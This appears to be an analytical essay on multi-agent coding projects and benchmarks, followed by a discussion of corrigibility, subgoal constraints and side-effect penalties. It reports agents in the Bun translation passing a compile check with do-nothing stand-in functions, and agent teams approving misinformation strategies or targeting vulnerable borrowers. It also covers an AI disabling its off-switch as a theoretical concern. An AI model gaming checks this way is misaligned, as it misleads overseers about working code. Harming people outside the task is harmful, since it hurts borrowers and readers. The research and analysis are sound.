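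Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler miscompiles ten of them. If an agent compiles 50 random files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, its build has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no miscompiled file and a 32 per cent chance of containing exactly one. Agents that draw different files will mostly find different bugs. An agent can isolate a single miscompiled file in about six builds by switching half of the suspect files to GCC each time. GCC lets the agents test one part whatever the state of the others, as the clicks did for the burglar in Simon's story.

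This method finds faults that a file causes by itself. Carlini still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. This might happen if each file came out slightly larger than GCC's version and the two together exceeded a size limit. If the new compiler handles 50 random files out of 1,000, it compiles both files of a particular pair in only about one build in 400, so such faults can stay hidden until it handles most of the kernel.

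The method also needs a working substitute for every unfinished part. Carlini had one because he was rebuilding a kind of program that already existed. A team writing a new kind of program would have no finished version to swap in.

Near the end of the project, agents began frequently breaking existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, an automatic check that runs the tests on every change before it enters the shared codebase. Each agent's local objective then included part of the harm it could do to other tasks, because a change that broke an older test no longer counted as finished. The check protects only what the tests cover. Carlini also tried to remove several of the compiler's remaining limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking existing functions.

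Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. His review is useful outside evidence about the compiler, but it cannot show how much using 16 agents helped compared with using one.

### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with more agents and a clearer plan for dividing the work. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 agents at a time to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

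Most of the design was already settled, because the new version kept the original program's architecture and each of the 1,448 Zig files became one Rust file. Before the translation began, Sumner and Claude also wrote a guide to converting common patterns and a table showing how long each piece of data must stay in memory, so agents working on different files could make the same choices without discussing them.

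The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents were sharing one folder, and one ran a Git command that sets aside all unsaved work in it. Other commands restored set-aside work or discarded everything unsaved. These commands are ordinary for someone working alone. A separate copy of the folder for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and made four copies, each shared by 16 agents.

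The translated code did not compile at first. Sumner wanted to divide it into about 100 *crates*, packages that the Rust compiler handles separately, but some parts had circular dependencies. Agents first had to decide where this code belonged and move it, so here too the engineers changed the boundaries between modules. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner grouped by crate and assigned to agents. The agents worked from a saved list of errors instead of running the compiler, which kept them from disturbing one another. However, a saved list can go out of date while other agents are editing.

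Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile. Some agents did this by replacing faulty functions with stand-ins that removed the errors but did nothing. The requirement that the program still work had been lost when he delegated the task. Two other agents already reviewed each change, and Sumner told them to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them. He reports that the problem stopped within a few hours.

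The agents also shared a machine. One slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, holding up agents working on unrelated tasks. Some of Bun's tests were designed to use up every available network connection or start about 10,000 processes. Asking the agents to be careful was not enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

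Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as they had checked the Zig one. The Rust version passed all of them before Sumner merged it, but Bun lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One involved a block size that was up to 2,048 in the Zig code. An agent set it to 64 as a temporary value to be replaced in a later phase, but nobody replaced it. This lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

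### Locks and planners at Cursor

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, published Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account of running hundreds of agents on one project. Lin explains that the agents at first had equal status and chose their own tasks using a shared file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would.

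For example, if each task takes an hour and an agent holds the only lock for 20 minutes of it, the team can finish at most three tasks an hour, however many agents it has. Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered a single task, so one agent's claim did not stop another agent from claiming a different task.

Cursor then let agents read the shared file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This removed the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting a large feature to work end to end. A team like this can complete many tasks while making little progress on the overall goal.

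Lin reports that giving the agents separate roles solved most of these problems. Planning agents explored the codebase and created tasks, worker agents carried them out without consulting one another, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but dropped it because it slowed the work and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

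With the new roles, agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin says that hundreds of workers sent changes to the same version of the code with few conflicts. The low number of conflicts shows that the planners kept the workers' edits apart, but it is weak evidence that the edits worked together, as the delivery-charge example shows. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser "kind of works".

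### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that these accounts lack. It has 652 pairs of features for 12 open-source software libraries. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. For each group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, which confirms that the features can work together. But the features in a pair touch related code, and the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77.3 per cent of the pairs.

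In the paired condition, each of two agents received one feature and worked in its own copy of the codebase. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's files. A program then merged their work and ran the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent implemented both features. The table gives the number of pairs for which all the tests passed.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Change |
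|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | −42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | −45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | −61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | −38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | −27% |

Across the five models, two agents succeeded 46 per cent less often than one. The abstract of *CooperBench* reports a 30 per cent drop, and the main text reports a drop of about half for the leading models.

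On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of this drop would occur even without interference if each extra agent brought another feature that had to work. If each agent succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three would all succeed 57 per cent of the time and four 47 per cent. The actual rates were lower, but the test was small.

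Letting the agents send messages made almost no difference to the final result. With GPT-5, 27.9 per cent of pairs succeeded with or without messages. Messages raised the share that succeeded after an ordinary Git merge from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent. But when Git reported a conflict, the test program could also try keeping both sets of changes, or use a small language model to combine them. These extra steps helped the pairs without messages more, so both groups ended with the same success rate.

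One pair of agents had to extend an item-grouping function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages and other text. The first was to add a setting for whether capital letters matter, and the second a setting for reversing the order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly gave its setting a default value of False. The second included that setting in its own version to avoid a conflict, but reported the default as True. Neither noticed the difference, and the merged code failed. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents had coordinated where to edit but not what the code should do.

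The instructions may partly explain this. They covered preventing merge conflicts, giving exact line numbers and dividing each file into separate sections, but not agreeing on names, default values or behaviour. The agents got better at avoiding conflicts, which was in effect a local objective, without producing more working programs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this way of coordinating than against communication in general.

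### Which tasks gain from more agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a wider range of tasks, drawn from six benchmarks. They used a single agent and four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked without communicating, and a program simply joined their outputs. In another, a central agent assigned the work and combined the results. In the other two, agents discussed the task with one another, with or without a central agent. Every arrangement had the same overall limit on computation, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

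The table gives the single agents' average success rate and how much it changed, in relative terms, with two of the team types.

| Task | Single agent | Team without communication | Team with a central agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
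| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Working in a command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

In the financial task, one agent can read company filings while another looks for news and a third studies operations, and their findings can be combined. Crafting an item is a short sequence in which each step changes the materials available for the next. In one example, the agents only had to look up the recipe, arrange the materials and craft the item. The central agent assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between agents used up limited computation, so part of the performance loss came from each agent having less computation for its own work, not from agents damaging each other's work.

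The bug-fixing result is weak evidence about projects like the compiler. There were only 20 tasks, and each was a single reported bug, which may not split into parts for several agents. The best kind of team scored about one percentage point lower than a single agent, a difference of about two runs in 160.

Kim and colleagues also use a statistical model to derive the rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The threshold comes from dividing two estimated coefficients, 0.040 and 0.236. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be quite different. In the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, agents that talked directly to one another still did 5.6 per cent better than the single agent. The model correctly predicted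 the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the cases left out when fitting it, so it may be more useful for choosing a kind of team than for this cut-off.

### The task or the agents?

Khatua and colleagues attribute the failures in their experiment mainly to the agents. Single agents completed many of the same pairs of features, so the features themselves were not too difficult, and one sentence about the default value would have prevented the Jinja failure. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. In 42 per cent, an agent ignored work its partner had clearly announced, and in 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. They attribute the remaining 26 per cent to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

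But all of these categories describe something an agent did wrong, so the researchers could not have attributed a failure to the way they divided the work. Besides not needing to talk to anyone, a single agent could also run both features together and correct them before it finished, whereas neither agent in a pair could run the merged program. This may explain some of the difference between the two conditions.

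The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the task matters more than communication. Teams that did not communicate at all improved performance on financial analysis by 57 per cent, while every kind of team reduced performance on crafting by at least 39 per cent. Communication still affected the size of the gain or loss, and on web searches a 35 per cent loss became a 9 per cent gain when agents talked directly to one another. The kernel is a clearer case, because Carlini got his agents working in parallel again by changing the test, without giving them any new way to communicate. Messages might have stopped them from overwriting one another's changes, but as long as they could all see only the same bug, there was little work to divide.

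The evidence suggests that the way a coding task is divided determines which decisions agents have to share, and that communication matters when nobody has made those decisions in advance. Sumner's translation guide fixed many of them before the work began, while the Jinja agents had to settle a default value themselves and did not. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) similarly argues that, besides assigning roles, developers have to decide how to isolate, combine and check parallel work.

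Better models may need less of this help. The strongest models in *CooperBench* date from 2025. The compiler and Bun projects used newer models, which apparently coped well with merge conflicts. But those projects also had much better tests, so they don't show how the newer models would do under *CooperBench*'s conditions.

Later benchmarks separate the possible causes more directly. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) runs hidden tests on code that has merged cleanly, and compares agents that have outdated information with agents that can see the others' finished changes. A difference between them would measure the harm from the missing information. The comparison doesn't test whether messages about plans or unfinished work would help as much as seeing finished changes. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), two agents have separate requirements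 that a single program can satisfy, and they can communicate only in some of the conditions.

### Checking that tasks are independent

Separate tasks and separate files did not make the Bun agents independent, because they still shared Git's stored work, a disk and a limited amount of memory. An engineer can test two changes, $A$ and $B$, by counting how many required functions work with neither change, with each alone and with both:

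$$I=G(A,B)-G(A)-G(B)+G(\text{neither}).$$

If the changes do not interact, $I$ is zero. For the online shop, suppose the two required functions are charging by the gram and handling gift orders. Neither works at first, and each change alone makes one work. With both changes, charging by the gram works but breaks gift orders, so $I=1-1-1+0=-1$. For two bugs that each stop the kernel from working, fixing only one has no visible effect and fixing both makes the kernel work, so $I=1$.

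Testing every pair soon requires many tests, since 64 changes make 2,016 pairs. It takes less work to test all the changes together and search for the cause only if something fails, as Carlini did with the kernel. A result of zero shows only that the tests found no interaction. They would detect a full disk only if they ran long enough with enough agents working.

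## A kitchen with several cooks: subgoals that carry constraints

The agents that cleared Bun's compiler errors with do-nothing functions broke a requirement that nobody had written down. In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such unstated requirements are part of what makes something a subtask. They developed the idea in a second essay in January 2025, using a cook as the main example. If they are right, a module that treats its task as one step in a larger plan would avoid spoiling the other steps, even if nobody listed the possible harms.

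### The cake and the restaurant

A *terminal goal* is an end in itself, and an *instrumental goal* is a means to some other end. In the second essay, a person's only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person would not mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But there is no cocoa powder in the cupboard, so getting some becomes an instrumental goal. While getting it, the person would mind a melted oven or a smashed carton of eggs, because the cake still needs both. Someone who wants the cocoa only for the cake will be careful with the eggs on the way out to the shop without being told.

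A simple way to write such a subgoal is as an optimization problem with constraints:

$$\max_x\; g_k(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_j(x)\le\varepsilon_j\ \text{ for every other subgoal } j.$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is how well the choice $x$ achieves subgoal $k$, $h_j(x)$ is how much harder it makes subgoal $j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the extra difficulty the plan can tolerate. A terminal goal has only the first part. Wentworth described his picture in similar terms, but said he did not yet have the right formal version.

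In a restaurant, the constraints have to cover more. The cook's terminal goal is now the restaurant's long-term success, and baking a cake for one customer is a subgoal. The cook does not know what people will order tomorrow, so he or she has reason to avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that any likely dish would need. Other cooks also use the kitchen, and if the first one uses some eggs and leaves the rest in an odd place, the others lose time looking for them. The cook therefore has to put things where colleagues expect to find them or tell colleagues where they are.

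Most dishes need clean plates, counter space and money. AI researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* when agents with very different final goals would all seek the same resources. They usually treat it as a danger, because an agent that wants only one cake has a reason to seize all the plates first. Wentworth and Lorell draw the opposite conclusion for a cook whose cake is only a subgoal. This cook leaves plates free for the others, who need them too, and washes some when that is convenient. A cook who protects plates, counter space and money will get in the way of very few dishes, whatever the others are making, so the constraints may be much the same for many different final goals.

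Wentworth and Lorell then suggest that an AI might not need a terminal goal. If all its goals were instrumental, it would try not to interfere with the resources that nearly everyone's plans depend on, and this would protect most people's goals too. One commenter asked what such an AI would be optimizing for. The essay does not settle this, and it leaves the exact form of an instrumental goal as a research problem.

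### A screwdriver that sprays flames

Wentworth and Lorell hope this will lead to *corrigibility*. An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when people correct it, change it or shut it down. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, also requires that the system not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. This is difficult because a capable agent cannot pursue its goal once people switch it off, so most goals give it a reason to resist, manipulate or deceive them.

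*Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* proposes that a system is corrigible to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool. People often make plans with gaps, such as deciding to decorate a flat with paintings and working out later how to attach them to the wall. This works only if filling the gap does not upset the rest of the plan. A screwdriver fills many such gaps. One that sprays flames from the back may turn screws just as well, but nobody could safely use it in a wooden building. Since a toolmaker cannot know which plan a tool will serve, a good tool has to lack side effects across a wide range of plans.

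The essay adds that people need to see what a tool is doing and correct it along the way. A drill that gives no sign when the resistance suddenly rises will strip screws and crack wood. Solving a subproblem extremely well is a problem only if the extra optimization produces side effects or makes the tool harder to correct.

The user of a tool also has to know what they want well enough to break off a subproblem, and for some problems that is the hardest part. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that nobody could simply ask a corrigible AI to "solve alignment", because people are still confused about what the task is. They also have no formal test for a side effect, because what counts as one depends on how people divide their plans, and describing those divisions precisely is an open problem.

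### Whose goals the constraints protect

The most detailed criticism of the kitchen essay came from Max Harms, who works on corrigibility at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He pointed out that the cooks share a goal. Agents that know they share a goal have a reason to coordinate and to make their actions easy to follow, so the example does not show that instrumental goals are friendlier in general. He predicted that an AI with only convergent instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason it would respect agents with other final goals.

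Wentworth replied that the AI would build these things only as far as it could without interfering with other goals, and would keep what it built available for others to use. This persuaded Harms that he had misread the idea, and he then distinguished two ways of protecting a plan. An agent can check in advance whether each action would harm the final goal, or it can restrict itself to local, reversible changes. Checking in advance takes much more work when several subgoals run in parallel, because the agent has to check combinations of actions. With a fixed constraint, it can test each action separately.

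He still doubted that constraints would work by themselves, because they tend to be either brittle or crippling. A rule strict enough to block every workaround may also block ordinary work. He preferred an agent that asks a person for help whenever an action looks less reversible than usual. That requires somebody for the agent to answer to, which an AI with purely instrumental goals might not have.

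The constraints also protect insiders better than outsiders. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a cook devoted to the restaurant might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. One commenter recalled a friend playing loud music in the woods at night. The rest of the group thought it harmless because no other people were nearby, but the commenter worried about the sleeping birds and squirrels. Another noted that a cook's constraints do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches, but thought the idea might still let designers specify an AI's goals less precisely.

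Outsiders get protection only where they happen to need the same things as the insiders, and even that may depend on a balance of power. An agent strong enough to succeed without the others would have less reason to keep their plans workable. Conflict is even harder to fit into the scheme, because in war and law enforcement one side aims to make the other side's plans fail, so a general rule against interference cannot apply.

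Even among cooks with a shared goal, interference is sometimes right. A restaurant may have to close for renovation, which stops every cook's work. Suppose it earns 10,000 dollars a week, closes for four weeks and earns 12,000 a week after it reopens. Ignoring building costs, it makes up the lost 40,000 dollars in 20 weeks and is better off from then on. A strict rule against making other subgoals much harder would forbid the closure. Somebody has to weigh the interrupted subgoals against the final goal, which is the checking the constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

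A further comment was that an agent has to protect the independence of its subgoals only because actions can change which parts of the world affect one another. For example, a cook who props open the door of the cold store makes the temperature of the food depend on the ovens. The commenter therefore suggested that an agent should keep track of the conditions that separate subgoals, such as the position of each tool, and preserve them. An engineer can likewise rely on a measurement of weak coupling between two modules only as long as neither module can strengthen that coupling.

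### Prices instead of constraints

Another commenter proposed replacing the constraints with prices. An AI that could not plan every motion of every robot at once might keep imaginary prices for iron ore, robot-hours and whatever else its subtasks compete for. Each subtask would then try to "make money", much as the two modules did under internal prices. The commenter thought externalities would not be a problem, because the AI could create a tradable allowance for each kind of harm, adding more as it noticed new kinds. Corrigible behaviour would mean respecting this system of imaginary property rights and helping to find harms that had no price yet.

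Prices handle the renovation better than a strict constraint does, since the closure can go ahead if its benefit outweighs the harm to the cooks. But the proposal assumes that the AI understands its situation well enough to notice every important harm. In the worked model, the charge on the first module did nothing about the delayed backup that nobody had recorded.

A third commenter supported the idea with results from economics. The commenter said that prices can lead to any efficient division of resources if agents never prefer less of a good to more and one agent's demand does not depend on what the others have. The second condition fails for social networks, which people join because others have joined. If two networks compete, everyone could settle on either one, and prices would differ between the two outcomes. The theorem also needs a form of convexity, which the commenter did not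 mention. Without convexity, correct prices can keep a system at the wrong plan, as happens under strong coupling in the worked model.

Harms found the price view mostly right, but expected some kinds of damage to be harder to price than to avoid. People respond to an AI's actions in complex ways, so it may be impossible to calculate a price for damage to its reputation. In such cases he would start from a cautious rule and consider exceptions one by one. Wentworth did not insist on hard constraints either. In terms of prices, his claim was that many different final goals would lead to similar ways of dividing up property rights.

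### Two measures of interference

Other researchers have written the same concern as a formula that an agent can learn from. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli set out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2020, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action changes its ability to do other tasks:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{Z(s)}\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

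$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The sum runs over a set of auxiliary tasks, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary task $i$ if it took action $a$ and then did its best at that task, and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the same total if it first did nothing for one step. $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. $Z(s)$, the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, keeps the penalty on a comparable scale across states.

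Suppose a kitchen robot has to fetch flour, and the auxiliary tasks are making an omelette, making a salad and washing up. Each is worth 10 points if the robot does nothing first, so $Z$ is 30. With $\lambda=5$, three ways of fetching the flour compare as follows.

| Way of fetching flour | Ordinary reward | Omelette | Salad | Washing up | Reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
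| Shortcut that breaks the eggs | 6 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Taking the master key on the way | 5.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4.5 |

The careful route scores better than the shortcut under AUP, even though eggs don't appear in the formula. AUP also discourages the robot from taking the master key, because its absolute value penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This matters for corrigibility because an agent that disables its off-switch can usually achieve more on almost any other task, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that.

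In the same year, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They reward the agent for leaving the world in a state from which it could carry out tasks it might receive later. When events are predictable and each future task is to reach some goal, one can write this reward as

$$r_{\text{future}}=\beta\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n_i')}.$$

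$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $n_i$ is the number of steps that task would take from the state the agent has produced. $n_i'$ is the number of steps it would take if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so slower tasks count for less, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the whole term.

If an omelette takes five steps by default and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its term is worth 0.59. Breaking the eggs might raise the number of steps to 15, which lowers the term to 0.21. Taking the master key might cut the number to three, but the term uses the larger of the actual and default counts, so it stays at 0.59. AUP treats taking the key as interference, while the future-tasks method lets the robot take such advantages if they help with its main task.

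The default course prevents a different kind of interference. In one of the grids Krakovna and colleagues used, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who is about to eat it. An agent rewarded only for keeping future tasks possible would have a reason to take the sushi away, since nobody can use it once it is eaten. In the formula, $n_i'$ is infinite for any task that needs the sushi, because the sushi would be gone by default, so the agent earns nothing by saving it.

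Both measures are based on what the agent itself could still do. Suppose the kitchen robot puts the eggs on a high shelf that only it can reach. Its own omelette takes no longer to make, so neither measure registers any harm, even though the other cooks cannot make theirs. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues addressed this by adding other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own. This requires the designer to know something about what the other agents want.

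The results have been encouraging, but the tests were simple. Turner and colleagues found that AUP, using randomly generated auxiliary tasks, avoided side effects in several small grids. They later tried it in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. With a single random auxiliary task, the agent completed its assigned task and avoided many side effects, with a modest drop in performance. Krakovna and colleagues reported that their method worked better in their grids than penalizing irreversible actions. In a kitchen or a codebase, an agent would have to estimate how well it could do on a vast number of possible tasks, and a random selection may miss the ones people care about.

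### Agent teams and the people outside the plan

Teams of language-model agents offer a more realistic test of whether unstated constraints are still followed when a task is split up. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical standards. Several of the researchers, including the three lead authors, work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude models.

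In ten of the tasks, the AI had to write a consultant's proposal for a case based on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, a bank wants to raise lending profits by 25 per cent, and its most profitable customers include low-income households that often refinance or pay late fees. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated the discussion. A language model then judged each proposal's business value and, separately, how well it followed principles adapted from the document Anthropic uses to train Claude.

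The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, from a collection where false stories tended to get more views than true ones. The second had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. For these tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted the false stories recommended and the sepsis cases missed.

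The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1. A negative number for ethics means the team did worse.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

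With Opus 4.1, teams did better for the client than single agents but worse by the ethical standard on all three kinds of task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference almost vanished for consultancy and sepsis but stayed the same for news. Shen and colleagues found no general difference between teams and single agents for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. All these models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

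Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. This accounts for about a fifth of the consultancy gap with Opus 4.1, which fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale when refusals were excluded. The researchers also had crowdworkers, who were not ethics specialists, rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. The crowdworkers gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the automatic judge gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from the judge's preferences.

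Shen and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that splitting the task was one of two main causes. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned financial projections or web searches did not. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines. But 37 of the 50 teams relied on the language model alone.

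The second cause was poor coordination. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one news run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. According to the paper's introduction, simple forms of review did not close the gap.

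The bank's proposals show which constraints survived. A single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and offered a plan based on customers' financial health, which scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team's proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. It recommended seeking customers in areas with household incomes below 45,000 dollars and keeping records to help defend the bank against regulators. The records protect the plan from a threat to its success, as Wentworth and Lorell would expect of a good subgoal. The borrowers' interests, like the taxi driver's, are not part of the plan.

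The experiment does not establish that splitting the task caused the gap, because the teams differed from the single agents in other ways. A team can continue when one member refuses. Teams also tried a wider range of methods in the sepsis task, and searching more widely for cheap policies may turn up more harmful ones even if every agent knows the whole task. Varying the size, roles and communication links of 90 consultancy teams made little difference to the gap, but all of those teams divided the work.

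Two further comparisons could separate these explanations. Researchers could write the same ethical limits into every subtask and see whether the teams' scores recover. They could also have one agent do the subtasks in separate sessions, without seeing the full request. If its ethics score fell as far as a team's, the missing context would be enough to explain the gap, without any disagreement between agents.
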